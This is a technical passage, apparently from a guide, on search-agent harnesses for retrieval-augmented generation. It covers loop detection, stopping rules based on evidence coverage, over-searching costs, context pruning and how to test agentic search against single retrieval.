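These results assume a tool that can detect when a search has failed. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried a simple predictor based on BM25 scores, tuned to refuse at most 5% of answerable questions. It caught only 37% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions. A language model that checked every passage caught 71%, but it refused 36% of the answerable ones.

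### Loops in longer runs

Search agents on harder tasks also keep searching after they have stopped finding anything new. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) ran seven such agents and found that recall levelled off after the first few steps, while a growing share of the results were documents the agent had already seen.

One approach adds a controller that runs outside the agent. After each search, it checks how many of the documents are new, how far the query differs from the last one, how much of the question the evidence covers, and whether the query is still on topic. It then lets the agent continue, gives it a new query from a different angle, or makes it answer. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents with the controller made 14 fewer searches on average, and their accuracy was three percentage points higher. Tongyi-DeepResearch gained the most, going from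 37.9% to 47.9% correct while its searches fell from 78 to 34.

Some of this gain may come from the controller's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was stronger than several of the agents and wrote some of their queries. The share of new documents was the most useful signal and took the least compute, since a harness can calculate it from document identifiers alone. Without it, Tongyi-DeepResearch's recall with the controller fell from 59.0% to 48.1%.

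Coding agents often have simpler safeguards. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares a fingerprint of each tool call with those of the last 20. It warns the agent about a repeat, then pauses and asks the user. In *RADAgent* (2026), which automates the analysis of DNA sequencing data, a message telling the model to summarize its work ended 12 of 14 loops. Both methods look for repeated calls, so they would miss an agent that rewords each useless query.

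### Building the rule into a harness

The enforced rule needs a verdict on each result, a counter and a way to block the search tool:

1. After each search, ask the model on a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful.
2. Add one to the counter if the reply is "useless". Set it back to zero for any other reply, including one that the harness can't read.
3. If the agent sends several queries at once, count the whole batch as one useless result, and only if every query in it failed.
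4. When the counter reaches $k$, remove the search tool and ask for an answer, or for "not found" if the documents are private.
5. Record that the rule ended the run, so you can check how often it fires and whether the answers are right.

The verdict requires one short model call per search. To avoid these calls, the harness can look for phrases in the agent's next thought that dismiss the result. For Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, the success rate with this method was within one point of the rate with separate questions. The method rarely worked for Qwen2.5-7B, which usually wrote no thoughts. You can also ask for the verdict without including the agent's history, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do. Their filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GAIA from 59.4% to 61.8%, a difference of only four questions.

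If you have a second index, the harness can switch to it instead of ending the run. Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents a slower backup search that always worked. When the main tool always failed, Qwen3-32B switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B did so on 17%. Disabling the main tool after five useless results raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 5.0% to 22.3%.

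To choose $k$, you can run the pilot for your step limit with the counter on but the rule off, then find the longest series of useless results that came before a useful one in each correct run. If 95% of these series are shorter than eight, for example, $k=8$ would interrupt about 5% of the correct runs. The step limit should stay in place, since the model may keep labelling useless results as useful. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops, reports that the LangChain framework comes with a warning that switching off its iteration limit can cause an endless loop.

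## Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

An agent can stop at the wrong time even when its search tool works. If it keeps searching after further results stop helping (over-searching), it wastes time and money. If it answers before finding the evidence it needs (under-searching), its answer is wrong, or right only by luck.

The most informative stopping check is to list the facts a question needs and look for evidence of each one. So far, this has been little better than a well-chosen step limit at saving searches. It has been more useful for catching agents that were about to answer too soon.

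### Measuring over-searching

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search after reaching the correct outcome. For a question that has no answer, the correct outcome is to decline to give one. A model can drift in and out of the right answer during a run, so they look at whole sets of questions and ask whether correctness has stopped rising while cost keeps growing. Their cost measure is tokens per correctness:

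$$\text{TPC}=\frac{\sum_q\left(g_q+0.25\,x_q+500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of output tokens, $x_q$ the number of input tokens and $s_q$ the number of searches. The weights are meant to reflect prices, but they count a search as 500 output tokens. At the prices the paper quotes, $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, a search costs as much as 8,300 output tokens. It is better to base the weights on your own bills.

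Suppose an agent answers 100 questions with one search each, using 200 output and 3,000 input tokens per question. The weighted total is 200 + 750 + 500 = 1,450 tokens per question, and if 70 answers are right, TPC is about 2,070. With four searches, 500 output tokens and 9,000 input tokens per question, the weighted total is 4,750. If 72 answers are right, TPC is about 6,600. This average understates the waste, because the two additional correct answers took 165,000 extra tokens each.

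Xie and colleagues built a test set of about 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some ask about the future, some contain a false premise (how many eggs do tigers lay?), and some leave out something essential (what is the capital of Georgia, the country or the state?). They then let o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, search more and more:

| Search turns allowed | Correct responses (%) | Tokens per correct response |
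|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85 | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70 | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05 | 9,120 |

The TPC values here are comparable only with each other, because the same model has a TPC of 1,020 with up to ten searches in the paper's main results.

Search barely changed overall correctness because it helped on the answerable half of the questions and hurt on the unanswerable half. Across nine models, it raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined from 54.7% to 47.7%, and TPC doubled. The first two changes are given in the paper's text as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes rather than percentage points.

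Much of the harm comes from the retrieved documents. The models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when every result suggested that a question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every result seemed to support an answer. Most documents describe what people know, so only 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer.

A short instruction that declining is a valid response raised the share of declined questions from 50.2% to 60.2% across six models and cut TPC by 24%. It also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. The instruction is a simple fix for flawed questions, which a model can often recognize from their wording. It won't necessarily help with a sensible question that your documents don't cover.

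Xie and colleagues counted wasted searches directly by cutting each successful run short to find the fewest searches that would have given the same outcome. The models made 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough. That is 70.5% too many, but only about one extra search for every four questions.

Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, examined 200 HotpotQA runs of Search-R1, a model trained to search, and found that 143 of its 523 searches (27.3%) came when it could already have given the right answer. Some of those answers came from memory, since the model got 18.5% of the questions right before any search. A search that confirms a correct guess is wasted unless users need a source.

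### How training encourages extra searches

Many search agents are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers and no penalty for searching. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked how this affects searching during training. By training step 50, the agent searched at least once in almost every run. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%.

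When each search carried a fixed penalty, the agent gave up necessary searches along with redundant ones, and its accuracy collapsed around training step 250. A fixed rule also goes out of date as the model learns, because the share of questions it could answer without searching grew from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

SAAS therefore adjusts the penalty to what the model can currently do. For each training question, the model makes several runs with search and several without:

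- If at least two runs without search are correct, every search costs a penalty.
- If only runs with search are correct, the penalty applies to searches beyond the smallest number that any correct run needed.
- If the runs don't settle the matter, there is no penalty.

The penalty applies only to runs with fully correct answers, so the agent gains nothing by guessing quickly. It also starts only after accuracy has stopped improving. When Tang and colleagues applied it from the beginning, average accuracy on seven question sets fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

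With Qwen2.5-3B, SAAS answered 45.8% of questions correctly with an average of 1.13 searches. The most accurate competing method, HiPRAG, scored 43.6% with 1.89 searches. With the 7B version, SAAS scored 48.7% against HiPRAG's 49.8% but made fewer than half as many searches.

The questions in all seven sets are about public facts. An agent that has learned to answer them from memory may also skip necessary searches of private documents, which is worth checking before deployment.

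### Checking for each fact the question needs

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and adds a separate check after each search. The check starts from a list of claims, one for each fact needed to answer the question. For the question about the founder's town, the list would cover the founder, her birthplace and the town's population.

A verifier, a 3B model trained on HotpotQA annotations, compares each claim with each new sentence and labels the pair as a match, a partial match or no match. If $c_1,\ldots,c_K$ are the claims and $E_i$ is all the text found by loop $i$, the run stops at the first $i$ for which

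$$\text{for every } c_k \text{ there is a sentence } s\in E_i \text{ with } V(c_k,s)=\text{match}$$

Roh and Han tested HALT on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. Each question came with a small pool of paragraphs that included the evidence. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-3B, splits a question into follow-up questions and searches for each, for up to eight loops. It stopped by itself on only 12% to 22% of questions.

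The claims came either from the annotators' supporting facts or from a 3B model that saw only the question. A real system would have only the predicted claims. The table gives exact match in percent, with the average number of loops in parentheses.

| Stopping rule | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 (5.5) | 30.6 (5.7) | 7.6 (5.5) |
| HALT, annotated facts | 19.9 (3.5) | 29.7 (3.2) | 8.6 (4.5) |
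| HALT, predicted facts | 18.5 (4.6) | 30.5 (4.7) | 7.5 (5.4) |
| Always stop after 3 loops | 18.4 (3.0) | 29.4 (3.0) | 6.6 (3.0) |
| Always stop after 5 loops | 18.7 (5.0) | 30.9 (5.0) | 7.6 (5.0) |

The annotated row for MuSiQue covers the 885 questions with usable annotations, on which the agent scored 8.3 without HALT.

With annotated facts, HALT cut the number of loops by 37%, 45% and 20% on the three datasets. Roh and Han counted accuracy as preserved only if the data ruled out a loss of two points or more. HALT failed that test on HotpotQA, where the estimated loss was 0.9 points but could plausibly have been as large as 2.6. It passed on the other two datasets, though two points is about a quarter of the score on MuSiQue.

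With predicted facts, accuracy passed the test on all three sets, but the savings shrank to 17%, 18% and 2%. A flat limit of five loops did about as well as this version, but HALT doesn't require knowing the right limit in advance.

Predicting the facts before any search has the same limit as splitting a question in advance, because the model can describe the founder's town but not name it. The list of predicted facts never changes during the run, and Roh and Han suggest rewriting it as evidence comes in. Bad lists did little harm, because the verifier never stopped the run when none of the predicted subjects matched the annotated ones.

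The verifier seems to check meaning rather than shared words. It normally stopped 67.6% of HotpotQA runs, but only 19.6% when Roh and Han swapped in another question's claims and 7.7% when they shuffled the words within each retrieved text.

HALT saves time but uses more tokens overall. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average run took 47.4 seconds without it, 40.6 with predicted facts and 30.9 with annotated ones. The verifier read 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than the agent saved by stopping early.

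When the agent searched all of Wikipedia, HALT stopped only 6.4% of HotpotQA runs, even with annotated facts, and 2.4% of runs on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions. Accuracy didn't change, and compute use changed little. The check was still informative, since the agent answered 39.1% of the stopped HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 10.9% of all HotpotQA questions. A system could use a full set of matches to decide which answers to show without a warning.

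### Answering too soon

The larger, 7B version of Roh and Han's agent had the opposite problem. It almost always stopped by itself, so HALT could cut only 6% to 9% of its loops. When the agent stopped, the verifier had not found every annotated fact on 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions.

Roh and Han then made the agent continue on those questions until it had every fact or reached eight loops. On the 511 affected HotpotQA questions, exact match rose from 0.162 to 0.323. Over all 1,000 questions the gain was 8.2 points, or 7.1 points with predicted facts. On the other two sets the gains were between 2.7 and 4.3 points.

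Most of this gain comes from searching more. Running all 511 questions to the full eight loops gave 0.311, only slightly lower. The check is therefore mainly useful for choosing which runs to extend. It is also imperfect, because 43% of the extended runs never reached full coverage although the evidence was in the pool, either because the agent's queries missed it or because the verifier didn't recognize it.

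Training doesn't reliably prevent early answers. SeekBench found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs, according to *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write documentation. Answering early is compatible with the redundant searches in SAAS, since an agent can repeat searches for one fact, never look for another, and still earn its reward by guessing correctly.

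Strong models also stop early when the first results look good enough. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked agents to buy the best product for a user's stated needs in simulated online shops. In the hardest version, each task had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, and only one was best. With neutral results, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought it in 90% of runs. When the shop promoted other products through its ranking, sponsored slots and similar devices, the model did not buy the best one in any of 50 runs. All 50 stopped on the first page with a product that met the basic requirements.

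Telling the model to search broadly and verify before buying raised its success rate to only 13.3%. Giving it a tool it could call before the purchase to explain why it considered its search complete raised the rate to 66.7%, and adding a fixed written statement of the user's request raised it to 80.0%. Each figure comes from 15 runs, but the differences are large.

The same problem arises in document search whenever a question asks for the best, the latest or all of something. If a user asks which regional office raised its fees most, a passage about one steep increase looks like a complete answer, but the agent can't tell whether it is without checking the other offices.

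### What each stopping signal misses

| Signal | When it stops the run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The model is sure of its answer | Confident answers based on part of the evidence |
| Global judgment | A model decides that the results suffice as a whole | One missing fact among many relevant passages |
| Per-fact coverage | Every listed fact has a supporting passage | Facts that nobody put on the list, and better candidates not yet seen |
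| No new evidence | Searches return mostly documents already seen | Whether the agent is finished or stuck |

Confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but the ratings that models give themselves hardly vary. In *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026), three models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each new passage, and 96.5% of the ratings were 5. The gap in probability between a model's top two choices for the first word of its answer separated right answers from wrong ones about forty times better than the ratings did.

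A search agent can still stop too soon. In one example, a model was asked for the title of a 1979 film of a Shakespeare play. After one passage, it answered "Titus Andronicus" with an estimated 30% chance of being right. After reading the next passage, it changed its answer to "The Tempest", which was correct.

Kieback and colleagues therefore stop only when the model gives the same answer twice in a row and its estimated chance of being right is above 25%. This rule did best of the 381 they tried. With passages from a small pool, it used 3.1 model calls per question and scored 57.4 on word overlap, compared with 54.0 for always making three calls and 60.5 for always making five. On open collections searched with BM25, its lead over always making three calls shrank to 0.7 points. The rule needs short answers and access to word probabilities, and they didn't test it with agents that change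 their queries.

A model's stated confidence is more useful for comparing finished answers. In *BrowseConf* (2025), web agents that claimed 90% to 94% confidence on BrowseComp were right at most 53.3% of the time. Answers below 70% confidence were almost always wrong, so low confidence is a good reason to try again.

Asking a model whether the evidence as a whole suffices works poorly without training. When Roh and Han had the 3B model that ran the agent also make this judgment, it stopped 43% of HotpotQA runs, often too early. Luo trained a 2B model to make the judgment. On 800 HotpotQA questions, it cut searches by 3.7%, and exact match fell by 0.6 points. Of its 69 early stops, 27 came before the agent could give the right answer.

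A judge of this kind has to be very accurate because the run ends the first time it judges the evidence sufficient. If it wrongly approves incomplete evidence 5% of the time and assesses incomplete evidence four times in a run, it will stop about 19% of such runs too soon. Making the judge list what is missing seems to help. In Luo's early tests, a judge trained to give only a yes or no lowered exact match from 36.5% to 31.5%, while one also trained to name the gaps scored 35.5%.

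When searches stop returning new documents, an agent can tell whether it is finished or stuck by checking how much of the question its evidence covers. The controller of Soudani and colleagues combines these two signals, new documents and coverage. If the evidence covers every requirement in the question, the agent should answer, and if there are gaps, it should change its query.

### Checking the evidence before the agent answers

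An agent can stop too soon or too late, so a harness should check the evidence both after each search and when the agent proposes an answer. In the harness of Wang, Ji and colleagues, the checking model tries to write the answer from the saved evidence. If a fact is missing or a link between facts has no support, the model identifies the gap, and the agent must change the direction of its search.

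Google uses a similar check in a product that searches company data. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a doctor who asks about a patient's discharge medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medications and diet. The checking model identifies allergies as missing and suggests searching for "rashes" or "adverse events", and the next search finds the information. The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly when it also had to choose among four document collections. Google didn't report results without the check, so how much the check contributed to that accuracy is unknown.

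The check also needs a stopping rule. The prompt in *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026) allows more searching only if the model can name a specific missing fact or write a query aimed at it. Wanting more detail or better sources isn't enough.

For such a check, the model can list the facts it needs before the first search, as *Don't Stop Early* (2026) does for each step of a research task. The agent can then fill in names as it finds them. For a question about the best or latest of something, the list should include the candidates to compare. One or two returns to searching is a reasonable starting limit, because many of Roh and Han's extended runs never found what was missing.

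A coverage check stops a search only once the evidence is sufficient, so it won't shorten failed runs in which the evidence never turns up. Those runs still need the step limit and the rule that ends a search after several useless results in a row.

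## Why answers can get worse as a run gets longer

An agent can find the right document and still give a wrong answer, which Liu and Zhu call a utilization gap. This happens more often in long runs, in large part because hard questions take more searches, but the extra searches also do some harm themselves. A harness can reduce that harm by keeping repeated passages out of the history, shortening notes on settled points and asking for the final answer in a short, fresh prompt.

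Suppose an agent has found the right population for the founder's town but keeps searching to confirm it. The figure becomes one line among tens of thousands of tokens. New results add figures for the surrounding district and for another town with the same name, so the model has more wrong figures to choose from. Each query also builds on the last results rather than on the question, so the agent may end up searching the town's history and answer with a population from the year the founder was born.

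### Accuracy by number of searches

*TAEC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ReAct with a single retrieval on visual documents, with each search returning up to five pages as images. ReAct kept every page in its history and could make up to 20 model calls before it had to answer. The table shows results for Gemini 3.5 Flash on ViDoSeek, a set of 1,142 questions with one gold page each.

| Searches by ReAct | Questions | Gold page found (%) | Correct when found (%) | Correct when the first search found it (%) |
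|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| 2 | 126 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| 3 | 71 | 80.3 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| 4–5 | 84 | 75.0 | 87.3 | 91.7 |
| 6–8 | 92 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 48.5 |
| 9 or more | 127 | 59.1 | 52.0 | 39.2 |

Accuracy stays close to 90% up to five searches and then drops sharply. In the last column, the model had the gold page from the beginning, so the drop can't be because it failed to find the page. The bottom figure comes from only 51 questions and has a margin of error of about 13 points.

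### Harder questions or longer runs

The agent decides how often to search, so runs with few searches and runs with many contain different questions. An agent that can't read a chart may search again, then answer wrongly because it still can't read the chart. Looking only at runs that found the page early doesn't remove this problem.

Running a single retrieval on the same groups of questions gives a rough correction for question difficulty, because its context never grows. Where ReAct searched once, the single retrieval got 86.7% right and ReAct got 93.6%. On the 219 questions where ReAct searched six or more times, the single retrieval got 48.4% and ReAct got 37.9%. The single retrieval fell by 38 points and ReAct by 56, so about two thirds of ReAct's decline probably reflects harder questions. The remaining third may still overstate the harm from longer runs, since ReAct tends to stop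 after one search when the first results suit it.

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of context length alone. They kept the retrieved pages the same, including the gold page, and added neutral text from unrelated documents. Accuracy was 78.8% with no added text, 74.8% with 16,000 tokens and 73.6% with 32,000. This 5.2-point drop can't be due to question difficulty, because the questions and retrieved pages were the same each time.

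The experiment shows that length alone makes answers worse, but by far less than the 44-point fall among runs that found the page. Wu and colleagues used a different agent from ReAct, one that writes a note after each search and shows the model only selected earlier pages. Unrelated text is also easier to ignore than a page about the right subject with the wrong figure, so real search results may do more harm.

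A single retrieval found the gold page for 989 ViDoSeek questions. On these questions, with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the agent scored 1.6 points below the single retrieval when it answered after one search, and about eight points below on average when it searched again.

### Where ReAct loses to one retrieval

Across four models and three sets of documents, ReAct averaged 61.0% and single retrieval averaged 60.3%. ReAct did worse in four of the twelve combinations, three of them with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. The next table splits the results for each set by whether ReAct searched again. The questions in SlideVQA are about slide decks, and those in MMLongBench-Doc are about long documents.

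| Documents | Model | ReAct's lead where it searched once (points) | Questions where it searched again | ReAct on those (%) | Single retrieval on those (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViDoSeek | Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.7 | 500 | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| ViDoSeek | GPT-4o-mini | −1.6 | 232 | 32.3 | 40.9 |
| SlideVQA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.6 | 765 | 49.4 | 57.6 |
| SlideVQA | Kimi K3 | +2.4 | 453 | 56.3 | 46.1 |
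| SlideVQA | GPT-4o-mini | −3.1 | 388 | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Gemini 3.5 Flash | +4.9 | 541 | 24.0 | 23.3 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | GPT-4o-mini | −1.2 | 264 | 8.7 | 7.2 |

ReAct's largest losses and its largest gain, 10.2 points with Kimi K3 on SlideVQA, both came from questions where it searched again. Wu and colleagues conclude that a search loop helps only if the model writes useful follow-up queries and can still read the accumulated context.

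Gemini's extra searches did not help it find the gold page more often on the 500 harder ViDoSeek questions. It made six searches per question and found the page 74.6% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a single retrieval. Over all of ViDoSeek, more than half of the pages ReAct added to its history were repeats.

On MMLongBench-Doc, Gemini's extra searches raised the share of questions with a gold page from 32.1% to 42.3%, but accuracy hardly changed. ReAct gave more wrong answers despite having a gold page, and fewer correct answers without one.

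### What TAEC changes

TAEC adds three controls to the note-taking agent from the neutral-text experiment. It needs no training:

- **Choosing pages.** The program retrieves 25 candidates per search and shows the model five.
- **Shortening notes.** Older notes that sound settled shrink to one sentence, and failed searches to a short reminder. Open points stay in full.
- **Sharing out image detail.** Earlier pages that seem more useful get a higher resolution.

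To choose the pages, the program looks for a set $S$ of at most five that scores highest on

$$\alpha\sum_{u}w_u\,C_u(S)+\beta\sum_{i\in S}b_i-\eta\sum_{i<j\in S}\text{sim}(i,j)$$

$C_u(S)$ is how well the set $S$ covers requirement $u$ of the question, $w_u$ is that requirement's weight, $b_i$ is the search engine's score for page $i$, and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the overlap between two pages. The other symbols are weights. The program always keeps the top search result and adds the rest one at a time. In practice, the requirements are two to four keywords from the question, and a page covers one if its caption contains the keyword. All requirements had equal weight throughout the tests, although the design calls for giving more weight to whatever is still unresolved.

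| Average over four models | ViDoSeek | SlideVQA | MMLongBench-Doc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 74.9 | 74.7 | 31.4 |
| ReAct | 75.0 | 74.9 | 33.3 |
| Note-taking agent | 78.7 | 73.0 | 35.3 |
| The same with TAEC | 83.4 | 77.9 | 39.1 |

TAEC gains more from avoiding long runs than from making them easier to read. With Gemini, it answered 93.5% of ViDoSeek questions after one search. Choosing better pages, used alone, accounted for 6.2 points of its 7.4-point gain over the note-taking agent on ViDoSeek. On the harder ViDoSeek questions, the gain came entirely from finding gold pages that the other agent missed, and the two agents were about equally accurate when both had the page. On the harder SlideVQA questions, better use of pages that both agents had found accounted for 5.0 points of the 13.9-point gain.

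The gain also depends on the retriever. With BM25, TAEC led the note-taking agent by only 0.5 points. When the test included MMLongBench-Doc's unanswerable questions, the lead was only 0.6 to 1.7 points, depending on the model, because TAEC does not help an agent recognize that an answer is missing.

### Mishandled candidates and forgotten conditions

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,243 wrong answers by eight open-weight models on five sets of hard search questions. For each run, an annotator used suggestions from a language model to label the earliest mistake that led to the wrong answer.

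| Earliest decisive mistake | Share of failures (%) | Median position in the run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandling candidates, such as settling on one too early | 27.2 | 50 |
| Never searching for or opening the key evidence | 22.8 | 40 |
| Accepting an answer that breaks a condition in the question | 19.1 | 84 |
| Trusting a source without checking it | 16.5 | 59 |
| Attaching a fact to the wrong person, date or work | 11.3 | 62 |
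| Answering without support | 3.0 | 100 |

Agents tend to forget a question's conditions late in a run. One question asked for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two ways. No such number exists, because the sum of two positive cubes is never a cube. The agent first noted that 1729 can be written as such a sum in two ways but isn't a cube. Later it decided that quizzes use the term "cube number" loosely, and it answered 1729.

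Agents that typically made more tool calls had a smaller share of failures caused by not finding the evidence ($r=-0.88$ across the eight agents). That share was 29% to 33% for agents that searched little and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. More than half of the heavy searchers' failures came from mishandling candidates or forgetting conditions. But when one kind of failure becomes rarer, the other kinds make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. The agents also chose how much to search and differ in their training, so the correlation doesn't show how a higher limit would affect a single agent.

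The 22.8% probably understates how often search fails. The annotators left out 431 of 1,674 wrong answers, including runs in which the search tool returned nothing useful. If all 431 had been search failures, the share would be 43%. The annotators also labelled the earliest mistake in each run, which lowers the share because an agent that settles on the wrong candidate and therefore never finds the evidence can count as mishandling candidates. Liu and Zhu counted every failed run without gold evidence as a retrieval gap and found that these gaps made up more than half of failures for most agents. In Liang and colleagues' sample, the exact answer appeared in the retrieved text of only 25.0% of failed runs.

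### Dropping repeated passages

Repeated passages take up space and can also push out evidence. In *DetouR*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that pass ten merged passages to a separate model for the answer. They merged the search results by reciprocal rank fusion, which favors passages that appear in several lists, so near-identical queries promoted passages the agent already had. For ReAct on HotpotQA, the share of questions with all the gold passages in the final ten peaked after two or three searches and then fell by 5.6 percentage points. The share fell by only 1.5 points when the program ignored the results of near-identical queries, and it did not fall when the program took passages from each list in turn.

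In a normal ReAct history, the harness can replace a repeated search result with a short reference. In *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the harness records each document's identifier and the exact snippet it has shown. If a search returns the same snippet again, the agent sees only the document's title and identifier, with the result's rank and score. A different snippet from the same document still appears in full. The harness never edits earlier results, so prompt caching keeps working.

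Removing near-copies as well can lower recall without hurting answers. In *Harness-1* (2026), recall was 4.6% higher with the near-copy filter off, because some gold documents were near-copies of each other. Answers to most of the questions compared were still better with the filter on.

### Shortening what the agent has settled

Long runs often end with the agent giving up. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that as runs got longer, four open-weight models increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer they doubted, long before the context window was full. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed earlier steps were more likely to end this way. Prompting the model to continue barely helped. On BrowseComp, it lowered the share of GLM-4.7's runs that ended this way from 58.2% to 57.8%.

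Cutting down the history worked better. In the table below, the accuracy columns show averages over three sets of hard search questions, and the last two columns cover GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp with a limit of 100 turns.

| Treatment of the history | GLM-4.7, correct (%) | Qwen3.5-397B, correct (%) | Tool calls | Runs without an answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 51.8 | 54.4 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
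| Summarize at a set length | 60.4 | 59.3 | 62.8 | 41.6 |
| Keep results from the last three turns | 59.9 | 60.1 | 50.3 | 5.8 |
| The same, plus summaries | 60.2 | 62.9 | 50.1 | 12.8 |
| Give subtasks to sub-agents that report back | 57.5 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 42.6 |

The agents made at least about twice as many tool calls, so some of the gain comes from extra searching rather than clearer reading. Many runs also reached the turn limit, and forcing an answer at that point might have recovered some of them.

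Strong models gain less from deleting old results. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the results of the last five turns and replaced older ones with a placeholder, while letting the agent reopen any page. On BrowseComp-Plus with a good retriever, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 62.9% to 74.6%, while gpt-oss-120b's stayed at about 79% and the model made 69 more tool calls per question. On GAIA, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. Any deletion rule is therefore worth testing on your own model, and again when you change models.

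### Restating the question

When a harness deletes early steps, it can delete the question's conditions with them. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes this risk and keeps the original question and a short task description whenever it clears the history. In *VibeSearchBench* (2026), where users reveal their needs over several messages, agents lost earlier requirements once the context overflowed. GPT-5.4's F1 was 0.25 in runs with no context compression and 0.12 in runs with two or more compressions, though the longer runs were probably also harder.

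A model can also lose track of conditions while the question is still in its history, as in the cube example. The harness can repeat the question and its conditions just before the model answers, and ask which condition each candidate fails. *LoHoSearch* (2026) tested an agent that checked every condition and also cleared its history and started again from the question. Together the two changes added 14.0 points on BrowseComp and 6.8 on the paper's own, harder questions. A fixed statement of the user's request also seemed to help in the shopping experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol.

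### Answering from a clean context

The last model call doesn't need the whole run. The harness can build a new prompt containing:

1. the original question, word for word, with its conditions listed;
2. the passages that support or contradict each remaining candidate, with their sources;
3. any condition that still has no evidence;
4. an instruction to answer from these passages or say what is missing.

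The neutral-text experiment most directly supports this, since the same pages produced better answers without 32,000 tokens of other text. *AgentSwing* (2026) found a similar pattern on BrowseComp. Agents that cleared their history and started again were less likely to reach an answer within each attempt, but their answers were more often right.

Clearing the history during the run can also help. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports gains of 10.6 points on BrowseComp and 9.6 on its Chinese counterpart from restarting with only the question and a short task description. *GLM-5* (2026), a model report, finds that accuracy falls substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens. Its agent keeps only recent results, then clears everything at 32,000 tokens. This combination did better at every budget than clearing alone.

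A restart also removes a bad early decision. Liang and colleagues reran 213 questions that Kimi K2.6 had answered wrongly. Starting over corrected 20, while resuming the old run at the point of the mistake, with a general hint to reconsider, corrected 12. A specific diagnosis and repair instruction corrected 37, but GPT-5.5 wrote it using the information that the run had failed, which a live system wouldn't have.

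With the earlier token counts, a clean final prompt holding 2,000 tokens of passages comes to 3,000 tokens, compared with 21,000 for the full history after ten searches. Caching removes most of the difference in price, so accuracy is the main reason to use a clean prompt. The step that picks the passages may leave out the one that matters, as Lin and colleagues' agent did when it pruned a large set of results. If the clean prompt produces "not found", the harness can retry once with the full history before returning that answer.

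## Testing the two methods on your own questions

Published results for search agents depend on the model, retriever, documents and questions, so they are a weak guide to how an agent will do on your own questions. A test on about 200 of them is a better guide, but it can mislead you if the single-shot system is poor, if your documents lack some of the answers, or if you leave out runs the agent never finished.

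### Setting up the comparison

Both methods should use the same questions, documents, retriever, reranker, answering model and judge, so that the main remaining difference is the agent's freedom to search again. You should also fix the prompts and model versions before the first run that counts. Wang and colleagues added a rule for nearly full context windows partway through their experiments, so only the later runs used it.

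The single-shot system should rewrite the question, search with both versions, rerank the results and pass several passages to the model. A weaker baseline makes the agent look better than it is. In *MC-Search* (2026), a benchmark of questions with text and images, the single-step baseline gives the model only the top passage, which is rarely enough for a multi-hop question. Ferrazzi and colleagues compared an agent with a well-built pipeline, and the agent cost up to 3.6 times as much. You can also run a plain search as a third method to see how much of the gain comes from better retrieval alone.

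The test collection should be as large as the real one. *BM25 Wins at Scale* compares several kinds of RAG on 28 collection sizes, the largest about 450 times the smallest, and the best method changes with size.

One judge should grade all the answers in a single batch, without seeing how each was produced. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test for web agents, the judge sees only the question, the response and the accepted answers. Reading the answers yourself wherever the two methods disagree is also worthwhile, because the result depends on those questions.

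Agents vary from run to run. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19.3% of runs used up their budget before submitting anything, and on every task many setups finished on some repeats but not on others. Three runs per question give you an idea of this variation, but you can't treat them as 600 separate questions in a significance test, because runs on the same question tend to succeed or fail together. The simplest solution is to run the test on the first run of each method and check whether the other two show a difference in the same direction.

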